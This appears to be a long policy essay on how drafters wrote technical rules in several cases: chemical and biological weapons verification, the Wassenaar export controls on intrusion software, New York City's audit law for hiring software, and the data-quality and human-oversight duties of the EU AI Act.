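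The treaty also had problems that no trial inspection could have prevented. The United States was late in declaring its industrial sites, and the OPCW delayed repeat inspections in other countries until it could make first visits to the American sites. The Acronym Institute reported that the OPCW expected to carry out industrial inspections at only "a token rate" in the second half of 1999. Better wording would not have stopped Syria, which joined in 2013 and, as OPCW investigators later found, went on using chemical weapons in defiance of the treaty.

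The trials did not solve every problem with sampling. The French had warned about it in 1989, yet the analysis of samples was still among the practical problems the OPCW had to solve in 2002. Challenge inspections also remain largely untested, because no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Managed access has worked in British rehearsals, but it has not been tested on a government that another country has formally accused of cheating.

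### Adding Novichok agents to the schedules

The drafters expected the technical details to need changing, so they created a simplified procedure for changing them, as others had done for the annex on medical identification in the Geneva rules. Any member can propose a technical change. The OPCW's director-general evaluates it within 60 days, and its executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council supports the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces the approval. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides.

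This shortcut does not apply to the rules on challenge inspections or to the core of the confidentiality annex. Governments and companies had agreed to admit inspectors on those terms, and changing them still requires a full amendment.

An early use of the procedure corrected a drafting gap. The treaty required 30 days' notice before anyone sent a Schedule 1 chemical to another country. These chemicals include saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for diagnostic tests. Since 1999, laboratories have been able to ship up to five milligrams for these tests without the waiting period.

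The schedules did not change until after March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal. The Convention already prohibited the attack, because it bans every toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. But Novichok agents were not on the schedules, which determine what members must declare and where inspectors routinely go.

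In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1, and Russia followed with its own proposal. The full conference adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. That is fast for a treaty, but a chemist from the Soviet programme had published the structures of several such agents in 2008, so governments had both the information and the procedure for ten years without acting.

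### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons but has no formal system for checking compliance (Tucker, *Strengthening the BWC*, 1998). Its members began negotiating a protocol to add one in 1995. By July 2001 their working draft had reached 343 pages, and the chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a compromise text of 218 pages, according to the Washington File (2001), a US government news service. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no modification could make it achieve its aims. The final session ended in August, and the Acronym Institute (2001) reported that the delegates could not agree on a report of their work.

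American drug and biotechnology companies had been much less willing than chemical companies to accept inspections. Seachrist reported that when negotiators circulated a proposal for "clarification visits" to plants, the heads of industry associations protested to President Clinton's national security adviser and two other senior officials. In *Biological Weapons Convention*, Woollett, who worked for the American drug makers' association, cited a 1999 bill in Congress which stated that a single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment. Losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

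The same bill proposed trial visits to industrial sites during and after the negotiations. Several governments, including those of Britain, Brazil and Australia, held practice visits at biological facilities, but the protocol's drafters never had a public commitment from the industry like the one made at Canberra. In 2004, three years after the rejection, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, invited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections in detail. CSIS cited the chemical industry's help with the earlier treaty as the example to follow.

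Biological weapons may be harder to verify, however well the drafters prepare. Mahley argued in the statement that Dando and Whitby (2025) quote that the approach that had worked for many other weapons was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". He had good technical reasons. The West German inspectors could compare tonnes of raw material with tonnes of product, but a few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so the amount in storage proves little. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

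Secrets are also harder to protect in biological inspections than in chemical ones. A chemical company can cover a customer's name or a temperature reading, but a swab from a biological plant might pick up the valuable strain itself. Trials could have shown how serious this risk was and perhaps produced a way to limit it, such as analysing every sample on the premises, but they could not have made it possible to count living organisms.

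The American decision also had political grounds. A senior official told reporters that the draft "added nothing to our verification capabilities" (Kellerhals, 2001). The government wanted to protect its biological defence work and existing export controls. An article published by the Arms Control Association before the rejection argued that the compromise was already generous to the United States on every point Washington considered critical. If that is right, further concessions on inspections would probably not have saved the draft.

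### How much the comparison proves

Two treaties are a very small sample, and they differ in more than their use of trials and industry's attitude. The chemical talks ended just after the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Negotiators held their final session on the biological protocol a few months after a new American administration took office.

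Chemical companies also had other reasons to support a ban. In the years before Canberra, investigators had linked European firms to Libya's attempt to make chemical weapons, and the Los Angeles Times connected the spread of these weapons to private sales that governments could not control. A treaty offered respectable companies a way to distance themselves from that trade. They might have supported one even without trial inspections, but they would have known much less about what they were accepting.

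The evidence for the trials is stronger than the evidence for the comparison between the treaties. The British technique appears in the treaty text, and Cooper explains which problem it solved and how officials discovered that problem. The early practice inspections failed in a way that the negotiators had not addressed in any draft, and Britain could correct its method before another country's inspectors arrived.

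## Export controls on hacking software, 2013 to 2017

The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention spent years learning how inspections would affect chemical companies. Many of the same governments consulted far fewer practitioners when they added hacking software to a shared list of controlled exports in December 2013. By the end of 2016, the United States was trying to change the wording of the software controls.

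The list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that had 41 member states at the time. Since 1996 its members have agreed on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. They change the lists by consensus each December, and each government then writes the changes into its own law. A company that wants to export a listed item needs a licence from its government, which may well grant one.

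### Why governments wanted the control

The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck (2018) describes how human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment supplied to Libya, while Privacy International, a British campaign group, pressed its government to restrict such exports. Britain and France then negotiated two additions to the Wassenaar control list, one for "intrusion software" and one for systems that monitor internet traffic.

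The British proposal had targeted "offensive cyber tools", according to *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (Omanovic, 2013). In the record of a January 2016 hearing, Kevin Wolf, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the commercial hacking software of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France as examples of the kind of products the negotiators had in mind (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017).

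### What the definition covered

Under the Wassenaar text, intrusion software must be designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". It must also either extract or alter data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software "specially designed" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with this software, rather than the software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing it, which in export law includes technical know-how. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, one reason for this indirect approach is that security researchers and antivirus companies need to send each other samples of malicious software. Another reason, given in slides from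 the Wassenaar Arrangement, is that anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone might otherwise have broken the law.

The drafters therefore knew something about security work. They also exempted software in the public domain and a few specialist tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes in code.

In October 2014, four computer scientists argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) that the definition confused a technique, changing a program's execution path, with one of its uses. Programmers use the technique all the time, and the four compared it to a carpenter's saws and hammers. Microsoft's Detours library uses it to repair and monitor running software, and BlackIce, an early personal firewall for Windows, used it to install itself. The Internet Governance Project reported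 that Rob Graham, who created BlackIce, said the new controls came close to "outlawing security research".

Some of these examples are arguable, because a program that alters an execution path does not necessarily evade monitoring or defeat any protection. The critics had a stronger case about research into vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system. Bratus (2015) later pointed out that software companies give low priority to flaws that existing protections block. The most useful research finds flaws that an attacker can exploit despite those protections, so a program that demonstrates one will usually meet both criteria.

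### A vulnerability report from Poland

A researcher who finds a flaw normally sends the product's maker a report and a short program, called a proof of concept, that shows the flaw is real. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," Bratus told Engadget in *Weaponizing code* (2015). He said that claiming a flaw existed without a working program would be like a physicist claiming a phenomenon without an experiment.

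Iain Mulholland, who ran product security at the American software company VMware, described a case at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing. A researcher in Poland who worked for a Dutch company reported a flaw to VMware. The team handling the report was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India.

By Mulholland's count, the report would have needed licences to go from Poland to the Netherlands and the United States, from the Netherlands to the United States, and from there to Canada. VMware would have needed several more to discuss it inside its American offices, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export. The researcher could not have known where he was exporting to, because VMware receives such reports at a shared email address, and half of the staff who take turns answering it are abroad or are not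 "U.S. persons".

This count is probably too high. The proof-of-concept program was intrusion software, which the members had deliberately left uncontrolled, and the rule the United States had proposed by then required no licence for exports to Canada. In written answers to questions about that rule, the Commerce Department said researchers could send samples and proofs of concept, and describe a vulnerability and its causes, without a licence. They would need one to export technical data for creating an exploit that could "reliably and predictably" defeat a system's protections.

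Bratus replied that researchers who send samples also explain how an exploit works and how to make more like it, because a company needs to understand a whole class of attacks to defend against it. A full explanation of what causes an unknown flaw also gives readers much of what they need to exploit it. Under the Commerce Department's distinction, one part of an email could therefore need a licence while another part did not. A lawyer might have separated the two, but Mulholland thought that small research firms would stop reporting flaws, or that their findings would end up on the underground market.

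### The proposed rule of May 2015

The Commerce Department usually turns a Wassenaar decision into a final rule without asking for public comment. While drafting the American version of this one, its officials began to worry that the text covered much more than they had thought. On 20 May 2015 they published the rule as a proposal and gave the public two months to comment, a step Wolf called unprecedented for a Wassenaar control. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it did not know what the impact would be and asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate research and testing.

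The proposal required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities, as well as products for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own network to find weak points. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

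The Wassenaar text had faults, and the American proposal added another with this policy of refusal. The policy was hard to reconcile with the department's assurance that researchers could freely discuss the causes of a vulnerability, because the most urgent discussions concern flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

A member of Congress counted 264 comments, and a later notice in the Federal Register (2021) put the number at almost 300. Wolf described the comments as generally negative. Many commenters said that the rule was broader than intended, described its target inaccurately, and would impose needless licensing on legitimate business, and that its control on technology could cripple research.

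People who worked in security supplied the details. The security company Symantec told the House hearing that it would need at least 1,000 new licences, up from fewer than a dozen, and that each application took an average of six months to prepare. Bratus listed ordinary defensive tools that the text seemed to cover. One was the "sandbox", a sealed environment where analysts run captured malicious software to watch how it behaves. It seemed to be covered because it exists to communicate with intrusion software. Training courses and student competitions also appeared to be at risk, because participants learn by breaking into deliberately weak programs.

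Human rights groups joined the industry in opposing the proposal, although some of them had campaigned for the control. According to the security blog addxorrol (2015), activists celebrated the 2013 decision, but it achieved "almost the exact opposite" of what its supporters wanted.

### Who had seen the text before adoption

Before 2013, the Commerce Department showed the original idea to its technical advisory committees, made up of company volunteers, and they raised no objection. But Cheri McGuire of Symantec told the U.S. House hearing that, to her company's knowledge, no cybersecurity firm sat on those committees. She also understood that the committees saw different wording from what the members adopted.

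Wolf said that he and the advisers had expected the control to affect very few products. They saw only later that other people could reasonably read "exactly the same words" much more broadly. Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation to Wassenaar, said the industry's reaction had surprised her team. With the information she had by 2016, she said, "clearly we would have negotiated differently" (Nextgov, *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber*, 2016).

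Lack of expertise explains this gap better than it explains the submarine rule or the ban on secret codes at sea. In those cases, people with relevant knowledge had described the problem and the drafters went ahead anyway. Security researchers could have predicted the problem with the export controls, since they identified it once they had the text, but officials had apparently not shown it to them earlier. Ganzer's admission also makes it unlikely that political compromise explains the American vote.

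The drafters knew that researchers exchange samples of malicious software, but not that they also exchange methods and tools. Standard export control practice made this worse. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), Bratus observed that export lists describe what an item can do so that officials don't have to judge what its owner intends. He thought this approach failed for software.

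### The drafters' defence

The people who negotiated the control did not intend it to cover security research. Experts from the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb trade in the systems used to spread and operate intrusion software, including large commercial surveillance programs. They told Privacy International much the same. On their reading, the words "specially designed" would exclude products that could merely be useful to an attacker, and reporting a vulnerability would not require a licence. The British government also had a financial reason to be careful, since it was spending £860 million over five years partly to promote the country's cybersecurity industry.

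Privacy International found this only somewhat reassuring. It noted that most countries had no definition of "specially designed", which gave officials some flexibility but confused exporters. Although it had campaigned for export controls on surveillance technology, it criticised governments for consulting so few people about the effects beforehand.

By January 2016, 31 members had adopted the control. Vann Van Diepen, a State Department official, said most members had been applying it for over a year "without apparent controversy". He suggested asking them how they had dealt with the problems American companies feared. If other governments could apply the same wording without trouble, perhaps the United States only needed to write a better national rule.

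Mulholland answered that those countries had no technology industry vibrant enough to suffer, which is hard to believe of Britain or Germany. The absence of controversy has several possible causes, which is a better reason for caution. Officials may have read the text narrowly, as the negotiators had intended, or researchers may have kept sending reports without knowing that they might need a licence. McGuire said that the countries applying the control interpreted it very differently, so a company working in several of them could not rely on the most lenient interpretation.

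A narrow American rule would also have solved only part of the problem. More than half of the vulnerability reports VMware received in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries. Each sender had to obey the law of the country they were writing from, and Washington could not change other countries' laws on its own.

### The changes of December 2017

In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. The American delegation took technical experts from the security community to that year's negotiations, but failed to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the wording. It tried again in 2017. Katie Moussouris, a security professional who advised the delegation, praised the result, saying it fixed the faults the industry had identified.

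The members made three main changes:

- They replaced the broad wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes more closely what a spyware operator does.
- They exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- They exempted software that only provides basic updates and upgrades.

Under the second change, the researcher in the Polish case can explain to VMware exactly how his exploit works, and VMware's engineers can pass the explanation to India, because both are disclosing a vulnerability so that someone can fix it. Governments kept the right to check that anyone claiming the exemption qualifies for it.

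The definition of intrusion software did not change. Hinck noted that it might still cover legitimate security tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response. The exemption applies to technology, so it does not automatically exempt software used in a training course, for example.

In 2014, Bratus and colleagues had suggested a more thorough repair, replacing "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software". This meant roughly software that sends out other people's data without the informed permission of the data's creator or of the computer's user or administrator. Spyware has to send the data it collects to somebody, whereas a firewall or a proof of concept does not. But plenty of commercial software also collects data from people who have hardly read what they agreed to. Bratus and colleagues argued that their definition would exclude advertisers and phone apps, but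 a regulator would have had to test those claims as carefully as the original text.

The United States took almost four more years to adopt the revised control. A rule of October 2021, which took effect the following January, lets companies export the listed items to most countries without an individual licence. The permission excludes a few heavily sanctioned countries and, with some exceptions, government customers in a longer list of states. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's authorisation.

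With that last condition, American officials moved towards judging how software would be used as well as how it worked. The Commerce Department expected the rule to have minimal impact and again asked for comments. However, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, called the permission "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of exports. A small company might therefore still need legal advice to find out whether it needed a licence.

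### Effects on research and on spyware sales

The evidence that the 2013 text harmed research is a few individual cases. The blog RCE Security reported that a student could not publish his full dissertation because he was unsure what the control allowed. Witnesses at the House hearing said that an American company had withdrawn from a long-established security conference in Japan and that others were reducing their research with foreign partners. They also said that Symantec was delaying a product while its lawyers studied one country's rules.

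These accounts come from opponents of the control and do not show how common such problems were, but they are plausible. In each case, people gave up legal or probably legal work because they could not tell what the control allowed. None of them had been refused a licence or prosecuted. The larger figures, such as Symantec's 1,000 licences, were forecasts about an American rule that never took effect.

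There is even less evidence that the control reduced spyware sales. Cristin Goodwin, a lawyer at Microsoft, told the hearing that Italy had licensed Hacking Team to go on exporting. Emails hacked from the company and published showed that it had sold its software to governments including those of Ethiopia and Sudan. She gave no dates for those sales, so some may have predated the control. Hinck wrote in January 2018 that there had been continued revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators, and that the European Union was trying to rewrite its export law as a result.

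Hacking Team was one of the companies the negotiators had specifically wanted to reach, and the definition covered its product. The Italian authorities could have refused the licence but granted it, so a more precise definition would not have stopped those exports.

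## New York City's audit law for hiring software

The export controls on hacking software covered too much because they depended on what a program could do, regardless of its use. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies largely according to how employers use software, covering tools that help them choose whom to hire or promote only if the employer gives those tools enough influence over the decision. The law concerns discrimination by race and sex, not the catastrophic risks that some later AI laws address. It is still a useful case because the city began enforcing it in July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since collected data on what employers did.

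### What employers must do

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

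The City Council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department published two drafts and held a hearing on each before issuing the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* in April 2023. The final rule requires the auditor to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a very low ratio as long as it publishes the ratio. But federal regulators have long used the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and may lead to an investigation. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners about the law. Most of the auditors among them called 0.8 a flawed target but said their clients expected them to address it.

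### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that decides who goes forward, the formula is:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply for a job, and the software selects 10 men and 8 women for interviews. The selection rates are 50 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women, which is exactly at the four-fifths threshold. If the software had rejected one more woman, the women's ratio would have been 0.7, so in groups this small a single decision can change whether a tool looks fair.

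For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's own example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, which gives the group a ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

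The final rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This exception would not apply to the group of four in the city's example, which is 2.4 per cent of the 168 people. But in a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough to measure. A group's share of the pool is a poor guide to whether its ratio is reliable, and a minimum number of people would have worked better. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had used this exception to omit a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

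### What the ratio misses

The ratio does not measure validity, which is whether a tool's scores relate to job performance. Software that scored a large pool of applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tool that gave a score for English to someone who had answered in German.

The audit also leaves out disability, age and religion, so a video interview tool that marked down people with a speech impairment could still get a perfect result.

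*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the median is often the wrong place to compare scores because employers choose their own cut-offs. If a company interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, nearly everyone it interviews may be a man even if men and women are equally likely to score above the median.

Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The researchers found that if all these applicants belonged to a single group, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

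When an employer has too little data from real applicants, the rule permits "test data" but does not specify how to produce it. Some audits used randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool. More than half of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rule requires.

### How the definition of a covered tool changed

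The statute, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023), covers any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that produces a simple output such as a score. It applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment. Since hardly any employer lets software make the whole decision, the law's reach depends on how "substantially" is interpreted.

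The department defined that word narrowly. Its rule covers an employer only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

The law covers a company that gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in its hiring decisions and gives an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. A second company uses the same software but gives the score and the interview 50 per cent each. The score counts for more than it does at the first company, but it no longer outweighs every other criterion. The second company can therefore treat the tool as exempt, provided it does not use the score to overrule its interviewers. Applicants cannot check the weights, and nobody can formally challenge the company's decision that it is exempt.

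Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments from the last round of consultation, in January 2023. Software vendors and hiring platforms thought the law was too broad. Civil society groups repeatedly asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and the department kept it. Interviewees who knew about the drafting also described lobbying by vendors and large employers to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had submitted comments for civil society groups, so they were not neutral, but the warning was on record before the rule took effect.

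The department could not have deleted the Council's words from the statute, but it could have interpreted them more broadly, for example to cover any score that an employer uses to reject applicants.

The department did not grant every industry request. Its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) records that one commenter in the first round asked it to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition, but it kept both. The second draft, of December 2022, changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus", but the final rule then widened it to include more kinds of software. According to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, the department dropped a condition that developers must have refined the software by cross-validation (repeatedly testing a model on data held back from its training) or with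 training and testing data. An employer could still exempt any of this software by giving its score less weight.

### The search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The team took a random sample of 391 employers, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

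The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

The study can give the share of employers who visibly complied, but not the share who broke the law, because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden a bad result.

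The sample also leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for any of the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and did not publish it. The results look worse in the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53 per cent of audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers evidently published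 some poor results, but neither collection can show how many they withheld.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DiNapoli's office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

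The city checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. State auditors later reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to a software vendor's guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city and the state were applying the same rule, so its wording alone cannot explain such a large difference, and the city's checks must have been poor.

The department had received only two complaints in two years, according to another vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Some people may have tried to complain and failed, because only three of 12 test calls went to the right place. The Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reports that the department had particular trouble finding breaches when employers disclosed nothing. The Cornell researchers had the same difficulty two years earlier.

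The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In 2026 the City Council also passed Local Law 25, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees but does not call for a new definition or a better audit (*Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026*).

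### Expertise, lobbying and enforcement

Lack of technical knowledge plausibly explains some faults in the audits. Someone who works with small samples would probably have objected to a 2 per cent cut-off, and someone who uses hiring software would know that few employers select everyone above the median. The rule also leaves much of the method to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that it does not specify how auditors should get access to the software or what evidence they should collect. Auditors may even exclude data from particular periods if they disclose the exclusion. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

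The department consulted people with relevant experience, including developers and auditors, and changed the scoring formula after the first round of comments. However, the city cannot regulate vendors based elsewhere, only local employers. Auditors therefore had to request data that the law did not require vendors to provide, and some vendors refused or cited confidentiality agreements. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, also places duties on the providers of high-risk systems.

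Discretion over who is covered is a stronger explanation for the small number of published audits than the quality of the statistics, because better statistics would not have persuaded more employers to publish. Critics warned the department about this problem before it adopted the rule, but it kept wording that industry wanted. By the test used for the earlier cases, this was mainly a political choice. Lobbying probably contributed, but the comments cannot show how much it influenced the department or whether officials thought a narrower rule was more reasonable.

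This discretion did more harm because enforcement relied on complaints. To report a breach, a rejected applicant would need to know that the employer had used a tool and roughly how much weight the employer had given its score. If the employer published nothing, the applicant would have no reason to suspect either.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a single continuing violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs. Some employers may therefore have understood the law and decided that breaking it was cheaper. A clearer definition would make them easier to catch but would not remove that incentive.

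Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to document their software and discuss its risks, and one described it as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Employers do not have to publish the same ratios for human recruiters, so applicants cannot tell whether avoiding the software would improve their chances.

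Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then look at what software a company had bought instead of asking how much its managers relied on it. But the law would also cover employers who barely look at the score. Wright and colleagues also propose putting all audits in one public repository.

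## Data quality and human oversight in the EU AI Act

New York employers can escape the city's audit law by giving a software score less weight, but the European Union's AI Act does not allow this. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The high-risk category covers AI used in areas such as hiring, lending, education, policing and border control, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain products.

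Companies that provide high-risk AI systems have several technical duties. Article 10 governs the data they use to train and test a system, and Article 14 requires them to build it so that people can oversee it. No company could have met either duty to the letter in the Commission's first version. Companies can meet the duties in the final version, but it does not specify how much they have to do.

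### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. It had technical advice from a group of 52 experts in companies, universities and civil society, who began working on its AI policy in 2018. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amended the proposal, and the EU published the final Act in July 2024.

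| Duty | Proposal of 2021 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, errors and gaps in data | "free of errors and complete" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| Article 10, coverage of the data | "representative" | "sufficiently representative" |
| Article 14, what overseers can do | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |

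During the Commission's 2021 consultation, technology companies and their trade associations objected to the requirement that data be free of errors, arguing that no real data set meets it. The Council and the Parliament both accepted the point. The Council added "to the best extent possible" in December 2022, and in June 2023 the Parliament proposed "sufficiently representative" and data "appropriately vetted for errors". The final text combines the Council's qualification with parts of the Parliament's wording. On oversight, the Council deleted "fully" from "fully understand", while the Parliament proposed "sufficiently understand".

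The Commission may never have meant the requirement literally. In one of its proposal's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, it called for data "sufficiently" relevant, representative and free of errors for the system's purpose. It left that qualification out of the binding article. This looks more like careless drafting, or a strict opening position for negotiations, than ignorance of how people build data sets.

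Judged by the three questions used for the earlier cases, the first version contained a drafting gap. Practitioners predicted the problem, and the legislators understood the objection and changed the text before adopting it. The governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement had not been able to do this because security researchers saw their text too late.

### Why nobody could have met the first version

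Many AI systems learn from labelled examples, such as photographs marked with what they show. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) measured how often the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The researchers used a statistical method to flag suspicious labels, then paid people to check them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, the figure was about 6 per cent.

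Those figures describe the sets as they stood around the time of the Commission's proposal. The sets contained these errors even though researchers worldwide had used them for years to compare their systems. A set of a million items would contain 33,000 wrong labels at the average error rate and 60,000 at ImageNet's rate.

Checking every label again would reduce the number of errors but not eliminate them. Suppose three people check each of the million labels, taking ten seconds each, and the majority decides. That would take more than 8,300 hours, or almost five years for one full-time employee. If each checker is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will still be wrong on about 1,200 labels. In practice, checkers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so the true number would probably be higher.

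Some labels have no correct answer to check against. Two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether an applicant was suitable, and asking a third would only show which view is more common. Completeness is just as hard to achieve, because no collection of past applicants includes every kind of person who will apply next year.

The requirement to "fully understand" the system was no easier to satisfy. A modern language model contains billions of numbers that its developers did not individually choose, and they often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer. The Commission's version would have required a provider to enable a bank employee or border guard to understand the system better than its developers do.

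### What the final wording leaves open

The legislators replaced one of the six faults described at the start, a duty nobody can meet, with another, a duty that has no agreed method. Someone still has to decide how much checking is "the best extent possible". A large company could spend the 8,300 hours in the example, and perhaps a small one could too if it delayed its product by a year. Article 10 does not specify whether cost affects how much checking is required.

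The text also does not distinguish between harmless and harmful errors. If 33,000 wrong labels are spread evenly over a million people, a system may still learn well. If they all concern one group of 100,000 people, a third of that group's labels are wrong, and the system may treat the group badly. The error rate for the whole set is the same in both cases.

Article 14 also leaves much to interpretation. It requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system "as appropriate and proportionate", and to intervene or stop it. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave financial advice in a high-risk area. It answered 12,000 queries a day, of which its owners reviewed 50. If a reviewer needed two minutes per answer, checking all of them would take 50 people working eight-hour days.

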